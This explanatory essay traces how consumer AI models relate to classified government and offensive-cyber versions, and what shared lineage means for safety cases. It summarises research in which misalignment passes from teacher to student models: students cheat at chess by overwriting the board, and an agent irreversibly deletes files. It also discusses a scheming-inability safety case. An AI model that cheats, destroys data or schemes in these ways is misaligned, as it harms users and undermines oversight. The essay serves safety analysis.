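# Consumer AI Models with Classified Offensive Relatives: What Shared Lineage Does to a Safety Case

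## Government and consumer versions of the same AI models

Several AI developers supply governments with special versions of the models they sell to the public. In the United States, they include Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Some of the government versions run on classified networks. Journalists have also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, uses an Anthropic model for offensive cyber operations, which break into other people's computer systems.

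A government model and its consumer counterpart may have started from the same trained model, learned from the same data, or been trained to imitate the same teacher model. A model's lineage is the record of these origins. Outsiders can test the consumer model, but tests of a model that handles secret material can stay secret too. If the two are closely related, the secret tests may reveal something about the consumer model that its users would want to know, so it matters which models are related and how closely.

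### How one base model becomes several products

A language model consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer first trains a base model on an enormous amount of text and code. At each step, the model predicts what comes next, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The finished base model has broad knowledge and skills, including programming, but it makes a poor product because it continues text and does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

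This first stage is expensive, so developers reuse the result. They save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at one point in training, and turn copies of it into products by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on narrower data or tasks. Fine-tuning one copy changes neither the saved checkpoint nor the other copies, so a developer can train one to chat with the public and another to analyse intelligence without the second affecting the first. The developer can still transfer what the second copy learned by building the next product on its weights, reusing its training data, or training a new model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

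Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with answers that decline them, or rewards it for declining, until it refuses such requests by default. The model may still be able to carry them out. A safety classifier is a system separate from the model that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them or sends them elsewhere. A developer can turn a classifier off for one customer and leave it on for another without changing the model's weights.

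"A special version for the government" can mean several things. The developer may have trained a copy of the model on new material, which changes its weights. The developer may have changed the weights only to alter how readily the model refuses. Or the weights may be identical, and only the classifiers, instructions and computers used with them differ. These possibilities have very different consequences for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies often don't specify in their announcements which possibility applies.

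The evidence on actual products also varies in quality. Below, "documented" means a developer has stated the fact publicly or it appears in a released contract. "Reported" means journalists have attributed it to officials or unnamed sources, and "disputed" means someone in a position to know has contradicted it.

### Claude Gov and the military chatbots

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025 as a set of custom models "built exclusively for U.S. national security customers". Agencies at the highest level of national security were already using them, and only people who work in classified environments have access. Anthropic said that, compared with ordinary Claude models, the Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages that matter to national security, and interpret complex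 cybersecurity data better for intelligence analysis.

These changes are documented, but the method behind them is not. Anthropic wrote that it built the models on feedback from government customers, but it did not name the checkpoint it started from or explain how it reduced refusals. Fine-tuning could produce every change on the list, though a standing instruction that the user holds a clearance might by itself account for some of the reduction in refusals. Anthropic also wrote that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but it gave no results. None of the listed changes is a skill at attacking, and the closest, reading cybersecurity data, is analysts' work. Claude Gov is a classified relative of the public Claude models, but the public description gives no reason to call it an offensive fine-tune (a version trained further to carry out attacks).

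On 31 August 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, added ChatGPT Mil and a government edition of Grok to GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform. Staff may use both for sensitive material but not for classified material. The platform had opened in December 2025 with a military version of Gemini and had 1.7 million users, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A person familiar with uses at OpenAI said most military work was routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting.

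ChatGPT Mil keeps data inside its own environment and does not use it to train models. This policy is especially helpful to users worried about lineage because it closes one route from the military version to the public one, but it covers only what service members type into an unclassified tool. The Pentagon's announcement promised "a familiar commercial experience" that is "tailored to warfighter needs", which could describe either a fine-tuned copy or the ordinary weights on a secure server.

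OpenAI's models also work on classified networks, under separate arrangements. In September 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official, told reporters that users of Maven, a military system for analysing intelligence and choosing targets, had seen newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok there (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had already announced deals in May 2026 that let companies including Nvidia, Google and SpaceX bring their AI systems onto its classified networks (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*). So commercial models are now common in classified settings, and most of the large American developers are involved.

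### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one set of weights, two products

The clearest documented link between a public model and a restricted one dates from June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together. Fable 5 was open to anyone, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, a restricted-access programme in which Anthropic works with the US government. Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world and was "the same underlying model as Fable 5", with some safeguards lifted.

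Anthropic has released or planned at least three versions of the same model, which share one set of weights but differ in their classifiers. In Fable 5, these classifiers are separate AI systems that check whether a request concerns cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or an attempt to distil the model. If it does, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice of the switch. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch, and Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in those sessions. Project Glasswing members get the model with the cyber safeguards off. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on.

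Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment, which looks for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with misuse, on Mythos 5. It then wrote that Fable 5's level of alignment would be similar, "given that they are the same underlying model". Because the weights are identical, it is reasonable to treat a test of Mythos 5, the restricted model, as evidence for the safety of Fable 5, the public one. But the same reasoning applies to dangerous abilities. If Mythos 5 can find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software, the model underlying Fable 5 can too. Anthropic acknowledged that without safeguards Fable 5 could be misused to cause serious damage. It based its case for release on classifiers which, in its own tests, stopped all progress on offensive cyber tasks when nobody tried to evade them.

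Mythos 5 is restricted, but its existence, its relation to Fable 5 and many of its test results are public, so this is still not a case of a public model with a secret offensive parent. The hacking skill belongs to the shared model, and Anthropic did not describe any separate attack training that only Mythos 5 received.

Later in June, the government imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw both models. By the end of the month, it had let the company restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations, as Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Anthropic has since redeployed both models.

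### What the NSA does with Mythos

The evidence on the NSA comes from unnamed sources and has changed over time. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave the first account in April. By then, Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, to around 40 organisations, saying its offensive abilities were too dangerous for wide release. Anthropic had named only 12 of them, and one source told Axios that the NSA was among the rest.

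In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations" and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* says the report's sources were "people familiar with the arrangement". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the engineers adapt the model and support its use, and Mythos could be used to break into networks in China or Iran. TechSpot, summarising the same report, noted that it was unclear whether the engineers help with live hacking, or whether Mythos is being used in active campaigns at all.

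The word "adapt" in these accounts, or "customizing" in TechSpot's version, could mean that engineers write better instructions for the model, connect it to the agency's own tools, or fine-tune it on the agency's data. Only fine-tuning creates new weights, and so a new branch of the model's lineage. None of these summaries specifies which the engineers do. The report can plausibly be read to mean that the NSA has an offensive fine-tune of Mythos, but this is unconfirmed.

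How closely the NSA's model is related to the public one depends on which version of Mythos the agency has. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, the model the public uses. It calls Mythos Preview a "Mythos-class" model and Mythos 5 an upgrade to it, but doesn't explain how one descends from the other, so it is unclear how closely Mythos Preview is related to Fable 5. Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 after the June export controls, but the agency may have kept earlier versions under prior arrangements, according to two people cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

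In a much-repeated claim from the same month, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos needed only hours to get into "almost all of our classified systems". The Economist's defence editor then reported that a US official disputed this, saying Warner had misunderstood and the work was a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack their own side's networks to find weaknesses. Defense One carried both versions. Even by the official's account, the NSA was testing the model's ability to attack, but on American systems and with permission.

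The New York Times published another account on 16 August. According to a Russian-language summary by Antipov (2026), *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, the newspaper's sources described permission to use various versions of Mythos experimentally. The NSA was checking the defences of US military networks and looking for potential weak points in the infrastructure of adversaries, including China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Searching for weak points in a foreign network is preparation for an attack, but stops short of carrying one out. The August account is narrower than the June headline and probably safer to rely on.

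### Anthropic and the Pentagon since the break

Meanwhile, the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, was removing Anthropic's products from its systems. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude to run fully autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" instead, and it refused. On 3 March, Hegseth declared the use of Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Decoder noted that the ban did not cover the supply of Mythos to the NSA.

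The department had used two different laws, and two courts have reached opposite results. In late August a federal judge ruled that the department had made the designation unlawfully, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in a separate case under the other law. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, but the request was still pending on 20 November.

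The departure was nearly complete before the appeals ruling. Vincent reported that Michael said in September that about 90% of the military's classified work on Anthropic models had moved to other suppliers and the rest would follow by the end of the month. In July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic products from weapons software by 1 September, but a month later, according to Antipov, a new order let them leave everything in place for the time being. A former senior official called giving up Mythos altogether "unilateral disarmament".

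Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI have taken over classified work that Claude used to do. These companies also sell to the public, so the change of suppliers affects the question of lineage less than it might seem to.

### The plan to train on classified data

Until early 2026, as far as anyone had reported, commercial language models in classified settings could process secret documents but were not trained on them. An analyst could ask a model about a report without changing the model's weights. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing having companies train models on classified data. The article's opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, describes secure environments in which companies would train "military-specific versions of their models".

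The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes how the training would work, citing a US defence official. In data centres accredited for classified projects, the company or the Pentagon would combine a copy of a commercial model with classified data, such as surveillance reports or battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon planned to first test how well models performed after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

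The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified data. OpenAI and xAI were the likely suppliers, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, since both had recently signed agreements with the department. The plan would establish a definite link between commercial and military models, because the military versions would be trained from commercial checkpoints and have their own weights. The classified-network deals of May and the GenAI.mil launches of August came later, but they concern running models rather than training them on classified data.

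Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, thought the main danger was leaks within the government, because a model trained on secrets might repeat them to staff without the right clearance. He was less concerned about leaks to the public, because the trained versions would be for military use alone. That reassurance holds only if nothing passes from the military copy back to the commercial model, and the reported terms only partly support this assumption. They settle who owns the data, but neither The Decoder nor Engadget mentions who would own the tuned weights or whether a company could keep the methods and lessons from making them.

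### What the contracts let pass in each direction

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to prototype military AI tools. Some of the contract papers are now public because The Intercept sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. It obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, and described them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

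All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision. The companies give the Pentagon access to their best models, briefings on how those models perform, forecasts of future risks and advice on strategy. In return, they may receive test datasets built around military uses and briefings on operational missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". The stated purpose of the exchange is the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

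A company could comply fully with this contract language, keep all military weights out of its consumer products, and still learn things from military work that shape its next public model. Suppose that a developer receives a military test set for cyber tasks and finds that its model performs poorly on it. The developer may then collect more training data of that sort for the next base model, on which its consumer products are built. The public model would then be better at cyber operations because of a classified need, even though it contained no secret documents or military-tuned weights. The Intercept's account gives no instance of this kind of influence.

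People can also carry knowledge, and an amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. The government blacked out the amendments' entire "System Oversight" section and redacted the descriptions of deliverables that it added to the deals as they grew. Two further documents contain a Pentagon request that OpenAI minimise refusals, but both parties told The Intercept that these were drafts released in error.

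None of the terms that The Intercept describes governs the return of tuned weights, classified training data or fine-tuning methods to the company. Such a term may well exist, since much of the text was blacked out and the other suppliers' classified-network contracts were still to come when The Intercept published. The Pentagon's published policy mainly concerns what the government gets from developers. In August 2025 the Pentagon issued a guide to intellectual property in AI programmes, which Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, explains as an effort to secure the rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade an AI system, with or without the original developer's help. Earlier weapons programmes had left the armed services dependent on manufacturers for such work. If a government modified a model by itself, even the developer could not fully describe the resulting version.

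### The link that nobody has shown

Anthropic has confirmed that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights. It also presents Claude Gov as part of the Claude family, which implies a shared base, though the exact checkpoint is unstated. No public record shows a consumer model that descends from a classified offensive fine-tune, which would be the most serious problem for a consumer safety claim.

That offers limited reassurance, because a classified programme would not disclose any consumer models derived from its own. But there is also a practical reason to doubt that any exist. Fine-tuning a copy leaves the original checkpoint intact, so a developer that built a consumer product on the attack-trained copy would be choosing it over the clean original, and would risk putting classified material into a product that anyone can question.

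## How one model can descend from another

A developer could truthfully say that it did not build its public model on a secret offensive one, even if it trained the public model on the secret model's answers. A safety case therefore needs a definition of lineage that covers more than copied weights.

The record should cover every step that produced the model's weights and all of each step's inputs: the starting weights, the training data, and any other model that supplied answers or scores. A public model descends from an offensive fine-tune if the offensive model's weights, answers or scores went into any of those steps, however far back. Two models can also be related because they share an ancestor or learned from the same material, even if neither descends from the other.

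### Six ways to be related

Let B be the weights of a base model, G the change that offensive training makes to them, and P the change that training for the public product makes. Each is a long list of numbers. Adding the lists entry by entry gives the offensive fine-tune, B + G, and an ordinary public model, B + P.

| Relation | Weights of the public model | What can reach it from the offensive work |
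|---|---|---|
| Identical weights, different safeguards | The same as the restricted model's | Everything |
| Siblings from one base | B + P | Nothing through the weights |
| Onward training from the offensive weights | B + G + P′ | All of G at the start |
| Distillation from an offensive teacher | B + D | Whatever the teacher's outputs convey |
| Merging | B + λ(G + P) | A scaled share of G |
| Reused data, environments or graders | B + R | Skills that the same materials teach again |

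The same public training produces a different change, P′ instead of P, when it starts from B + G, because each adjustment in training depends on the weights at that moment. D is the change from imitating the offensive teacher, and R is the change from training on the reused materials.

Identical weights, as in Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are the simplest case, because there is only one model. Siblings share only what was already in their base model, B, but that can include weaknesses. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Prompts optimised against a base model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts optimised against unrelated models. A flaw that a classified team finds in its offensive model may therefore come from B,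 and if so, the public sibling probably has it too.

Merging needs no further training. The developer subtracts the base model's weights from each fine-tuned model's weights to get its update, then adds the updates back to the base, scaled by a factor λ. *ResMerge* (2026) gives the general formula. For one offensive and one public model, it is B + λ(G + P), where B is the base and G and P are the offensive and public updates. The merged model can keep most of both parents' abilities. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that, in the experiments that introduced this method, merging two models preserved 98.9% of their specialised performance and merging eight preserved 91.2%. The method relies on a shared ancestor. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that adding updates works when the fine-tuned models have stayed close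 enough to that ancestor that weights between theirs also make good models.

A developer might merge in a classified relative for a harmless skill, such as reading network logs, but the formula adds all of G, not just the part the developer wanted. Merging can also transfer unwanted behaviour. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Hammoud and colleagues that merging a misaligned model (one with harmful tendencies) with aligned ones can compromise safety.

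In distillation, the student trains on the teacher's text, or on the teacher's probabilities for each next word, without receiving G itself. This training produces a separate change, D, that makes the student respond like the teacher. If the text shows attacks, the student learns about them by imitation, and it can do so even if it comes from a different base. Its resemblance to the teacher can also outlast later training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined twelve models that various teams had further trained from students of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. All twelve still resembled R1 more than their original bases did. Resemblance is weaker evidence than retained skill would be, but it is a good reason for a lineage record to go back further than the immediate parent.

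Reused materials are those that were used to train G, though they contain no part of G itself. They include transcripts of attacks, practice environments (simulated networks in which a model attempts break-ins and a program scores the result), and grading models that judge the trained model's answers. A developer who trains a public model on enough of these materials can reproduce much of G's skill.

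Real models often combine several of these relations. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) catalogued 143 models in the family of one public checkpoint, Qwen 2.5-7B. Developers had made them by fine-tuning, merging, or both in sequence.

### Why direction matters

Fine-tuning a copy of a model leaves the original file unchanged, so what a public model inherits depends on which saved file its training started from. Suppose a developer saves a model in March, trains a copy of it for offensive use in April, and starts training the public product from the March file in May. The public model is newer than the offensive one but inherits nothing from the April training through its weights. If the developer had started from the April file instead, the public model would have begun with all the changes that training made.

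The same asymmetry applies to flaws, as Ogawa and colleagues point out: vulnerabilities spread from parent to child but not from child to parent. A measure of output similarity can't show which model came first, because it gives the same result in both directions. A developer that admits only that its public and classified models are "closely related" has therefore left out the most important fact, which is whether one descends from the other and in which direction. Under the Pentagon's reported plan, the military versions would be B + P + G, and the public model, as their ancestor, would inherit nothing from them through the weights.

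The public model may also branch off partway through the offensive training. If it branched off between two stages, it would have received the first stage of that training, even though a family tree might show it only as a relative of the finished offensive model. If the developer mixed attack material into the training of the base model, B, every branch starts with the offensive skill.

### Subliminal learning

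Distillation is the hardest relation to assess, because a student can pick up traits from its teacher that nobody can find in the training text. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025. They instructed a language model to love owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't purely correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. This student became more likely to name owls when asked for its favourite animal. For comparison, they trained a control student on numbers from a teacher without that instruction.

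The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning, and when its trait came from fine-tuning instead of an instruction. Misalignment also transferred from teacher to student. But the preference did not transfer when teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment independently, with 10,000 filtered answers per student, and confirmed the animal result on Qwen. Qwen students trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him as their favourite politician in about 78% of answers, against 0.06% for the control. But Mistral's Ministral showed almost no effect, and when the teacher favoured elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen students became less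 likely to name that animal. The researchers also trained a simple statistical classifier to tell the numbers of a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a developer screening the data would probably have found nothing wrong.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the shared starting point matters. In the notation above, the teacher has weights B + G, where G is small, and the student starts from B. On any given inputs, their outputs differ by approximately JG, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. One training step to close that gap changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJG, where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying this change by G entry by entry and adding up the products shows whether the step leads towards the teacher.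 The total is η|JG|², which is never negative. The student's first step therefore can't point away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about, and it points partly towards the teacher whenever G affects the outputs. If the student starts from another base, the gap also includes all the differences between the two bases, and the guarantee is lost.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers one small step near the shared start, not a whole training run. Months of offensive training could take the teacher far from B. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer runs on a small network that reads handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to read digits using only the ten. The student began with the same initial weights and learned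 only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then read 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers removed the part of each training step that also helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, traced the effect to the layers that both sets of outputs share and found that it required a shared start.

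### How far the effect extends

Later studies of language models reach different conclusions about whether the shared start is strictly necessary. For *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small models on number sequences and counted how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every control did. When teacher and student had the same base, 97% of runs in one model family passed this test, and the typical rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of training data were different, 19% passed, with a typical rise of under one point. The effect can therefore occur between different bases, but it is usually far weaker.

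The gap closed when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, and a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But those probabilities included the one for the word "bear" itself, so the signal was less hidden than in a list of numbers.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which most of the experiments used. LoRA saves computation by freezing the model's weights and training a small add-on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and that it mostly faded when the standing instruction at test time differed from the one used in training. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also saw it only with LoRA. They propose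 that the student learns to shift its internal activity in a single direction, which represents "owl" in the teacher's model but may represent nothing in another. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't be strictly necessary. It is still uncertain how strong the effect would be in a developer's full-scale training.

An ability to break into computers is also very different from a preference for owls. The best evidence on skills comes from *Beyond Owls*, by Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026). They invented an arbitrary mathematical function that no model could have seen before and trained a teacher on 50,000 examples of it. The teacher then wrote lists of words and answered everyday requests, and the researchers removed any output that contained digits or words related to the task. The predictions of a student trained on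 the remaining outputs explained 38% of the variation in the function's values, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple straight-line formula. The student needed the teacher's word probabilities to achieve this. A student that saw only the teacher's text learned the format of the answers but nothing about their values.

Skills transferred more easily when the student already had them in part. In the same study, the base model counted letters in a phrase correctly 27% of the time. After training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, without access to the teacher's probabilities, the student reached 44%, or 60% when a different set of weights was trained. The effect disappeared when the student and teacher came from different base models.

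Inclinations passed from teacher to student more strongly than new skills did. Dubiński and colleagues pushed a teacher model to cheat at a computer chess game, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. A student trained only on number sequences the teacher generated tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. The paper calls this "hacking", but the experiment measured willingness to cheat, not skill at breaking into systems.

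In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a more realistic danger. Their teacher model tended to delete files and accounts when milder actions were available. They had it write plans for safe tasks, removed every plan that mentioned deletion, and trained a student model on the rest. In a simulation where the student's commands took effect, 34% of its sessions ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6% for the untrained model and 11% for a student of a teacher trained to prefer reversible actions. Results varied widely between training runs. Students didn't pick up the behavior from a teacher trained to delete things only after a trigger phrase, but that teacher had itself learned the behavior only weakly.

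The most worrying case for a consumer model is one in which a developer uses a capable classified model to write ordinary training material for the next public one, such as maths solutions and polite conversation. Both models come from B, and the effect is strongest when models share an origin. Filtering out attack code would not rule out the transfer of inclinations, such as a readiness to attack without checking for permission.

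Such text is much less likely to transfer a complete hacking skill. Hacking combines detailed knowledge of software with long sequences of decisions, and the experiments only partly transferred one small function. The letter-counting result is more concerning, because current base models already have some hacking ability that a skilled teacher's text might strengthen, though no experiment here tested that. Text that looks harmless but has technical content is probably a bigger risk. An offensive model's explanations of software bugs could pass any filter for attacks and still teach a student how to find such bugs, without any hidden signal.

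### Bug fixes, environments and know-how

A developer may also reuse only a small part of the secret work in its public models. If engineers on the offensive project discover that the training code miscalculates rewards, they will want to correct it for every model the company trains. The correction may make the public model better at everything, including hacking, but it transfers nothing the offensive model learned, so a safety case shouldn't count it as lineage.

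The term "bug fix" can also cover distillation and merging. If a model gives up too early on long tasks, the fix is likely to be new training examples, and training on examples written by the offensive model is distillation. If the fix is a set of altered weights taken from the offensive branch, it is merging. The safety case should therefore specify what form each fix took.

Training environments should count as a line of descent, even when no weights or text come back with them from the secret branch. An environment that rewards successful break-ins will teach break-ins to any model trained in it, and with enough training the public model could match the offensive one. A true statement that the public model contains no offensive weights would then be badly misleading. A model rewarded only for finding and repairing flaws still learns to find them, so removing the final attack from the exercise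 helps less than it may seem to. If the secret team borrowed an environment that the public team already used, nothing has come back from the secret branch, and the record should list the environment as part of the public model's own training.

Grading models belong in the record for a similar reason. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, had student models write all their own training answers while a misaligned teacher only scored the likelihood of each word. The students still became misaligned, more so than students that copied the teacher's text. A grader that gives one mark per answer conveys much less information, but it still steers the student towards answers it scores highly.

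A model can pass on a trait by selecting another model's training data from existing texts. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects existing examples by how well they agree with a teacher that has the trait, and Tang and colleagues cite evidence that preferences can cross between model families this way. If an offensive model scored or selected the public model's training data, the safety case should treat it as a teacher, regardless of who wrote the data.

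Know-how is the most difficult case. Engineers who have built an offensive model know which exercises worked and in what order to use them, and this might help a public team more than a leaked dataset would. I would still leave know-how out of the definition, because nobody can list everything an engineer remembers, and counting it would make every later model at the company, and at the engineer's next employer, a descendant of the secret one. When know-how leads to a new dataset or environment, the record should include it. For other know-how, the safety case can state that staff moved between the projects and rely on tests of what the public model can do.

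The information-sharing terms in the Pentagon's contracts cover both know-how and material that can become part of a public model's lineage. A briefing on threats is know-how, and so is a military test set if developers only read the results. But if they use the scores to choose which checkpoint to release, the test set belongs in the public model's lineage because it helped select the weights.

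## The safety case and the premises that lineage affects

A safety case starts from a claim about harm, such as "this model won't help a novice attack a power station", and works down to evidence, which for AI models is mostly test results. The model's lineage affects some of the steps in between. An offensive relative can make a step less believable, but it can also make one more believable, because its operators have already learned what the shared base model can do after training for attack.

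### How claims, arguments and evidence fit together

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The method has since spread to aerospace, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Under this approach, regulators set a goal and the company has to argue that it has met it, instead of following a fixed list of rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts for AI, requires a case that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A case written for cleared analysts on an isolated network therefore doesn't carry over to a consumer app, even if the weights are the same.

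In *Safety Cases* (March 2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues described how developers of advanced AI could make a safety case. A developer could argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures prevent one, that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause one, or that a credible AI adviser has judged the model safe. They expected developers to move through these arguments in roughly that order as models improved.

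Two arguments are most relevant to the misuse of a public model. The inability argument is that the model can't do the harmful task. The safeguard argument is that it can, but that protections such as refusal training, safety classifiers and account bans stop people from misusing it.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to write an inability argument about cyberattacks. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can check that directly, so the developer replaces it with narrower and narrower claims until evidence can settle each one. One such claim might be that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a certain set of tasks. An argument connects a claim to the narrower ones beneath it. If the argument divides a claim into parts, the developer must also show that the parts cover the whole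 claim. If it substitutes one thing for another, such as a test for a real attack, the developer must show that the two are alike in the way that matters. A defeater is a reason why a step in the argument might fail even though the evidence is accurate.

Lineage affects a safety case most when a developer substitutes one model's results for another's. Anthropic's inference from Mythos 5's alignment to Fable 5's was sound because the two models share weights. A developer that relied on results from a separately fine-tuned sibling would also have to show that the fine-tuning hadn't changed the ability in question. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists comparative arguments as a separate type, and the EU's code of practice sets conditions for relying on a "reference model".

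A safety case can be unsound even if its tests are accurate. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. DeepMind reasoned in part that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to do so. The reviewers pointed to two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused 45 minutes of mistaken orders and losses of more than $460 million. Neither accident involved stealth, so a low stealth score is less reassuring than DeepMind supposed.

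The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "AI model" in the case meant the language model alone or included its tools, memory and guardrails. That ambiguity would be serious for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ only in their guardrails.

### Current practice at Google and Anthropic

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google tests a new frontier model against "critical capability levels", including one for cyberattacks, before its first outside release. If the model reaches none of these levels or the lower ones that Google also tracks, Google treats the risk as acceptable on that ground alone, which is an inability argument. If it reaches the critical level for cyberattacks, Google adds safeguards and writes a safety case, and an internal governance body must approve the remaining risk before release.

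For later versions, Google asks whether the model has become meaningfully more capable since the last checkpoint it fully assessed. It considers factors including size, general benchmark scores, and provenance, so ancestry already counts, though Google doesn't explain how much. Ancestry could matter a lot if the ancestor is an offensive model, because a narrow gain in hacking skill might barely change a general benchmark score.

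Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of the most capable models make a "strong argument" against catastrophic harm from use of the product or theft of the weights. Its table of dangerous thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but has no row for cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found it odd that the company's August 2026 report also left cyber out of its core threat models, but acknowledged the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to include.

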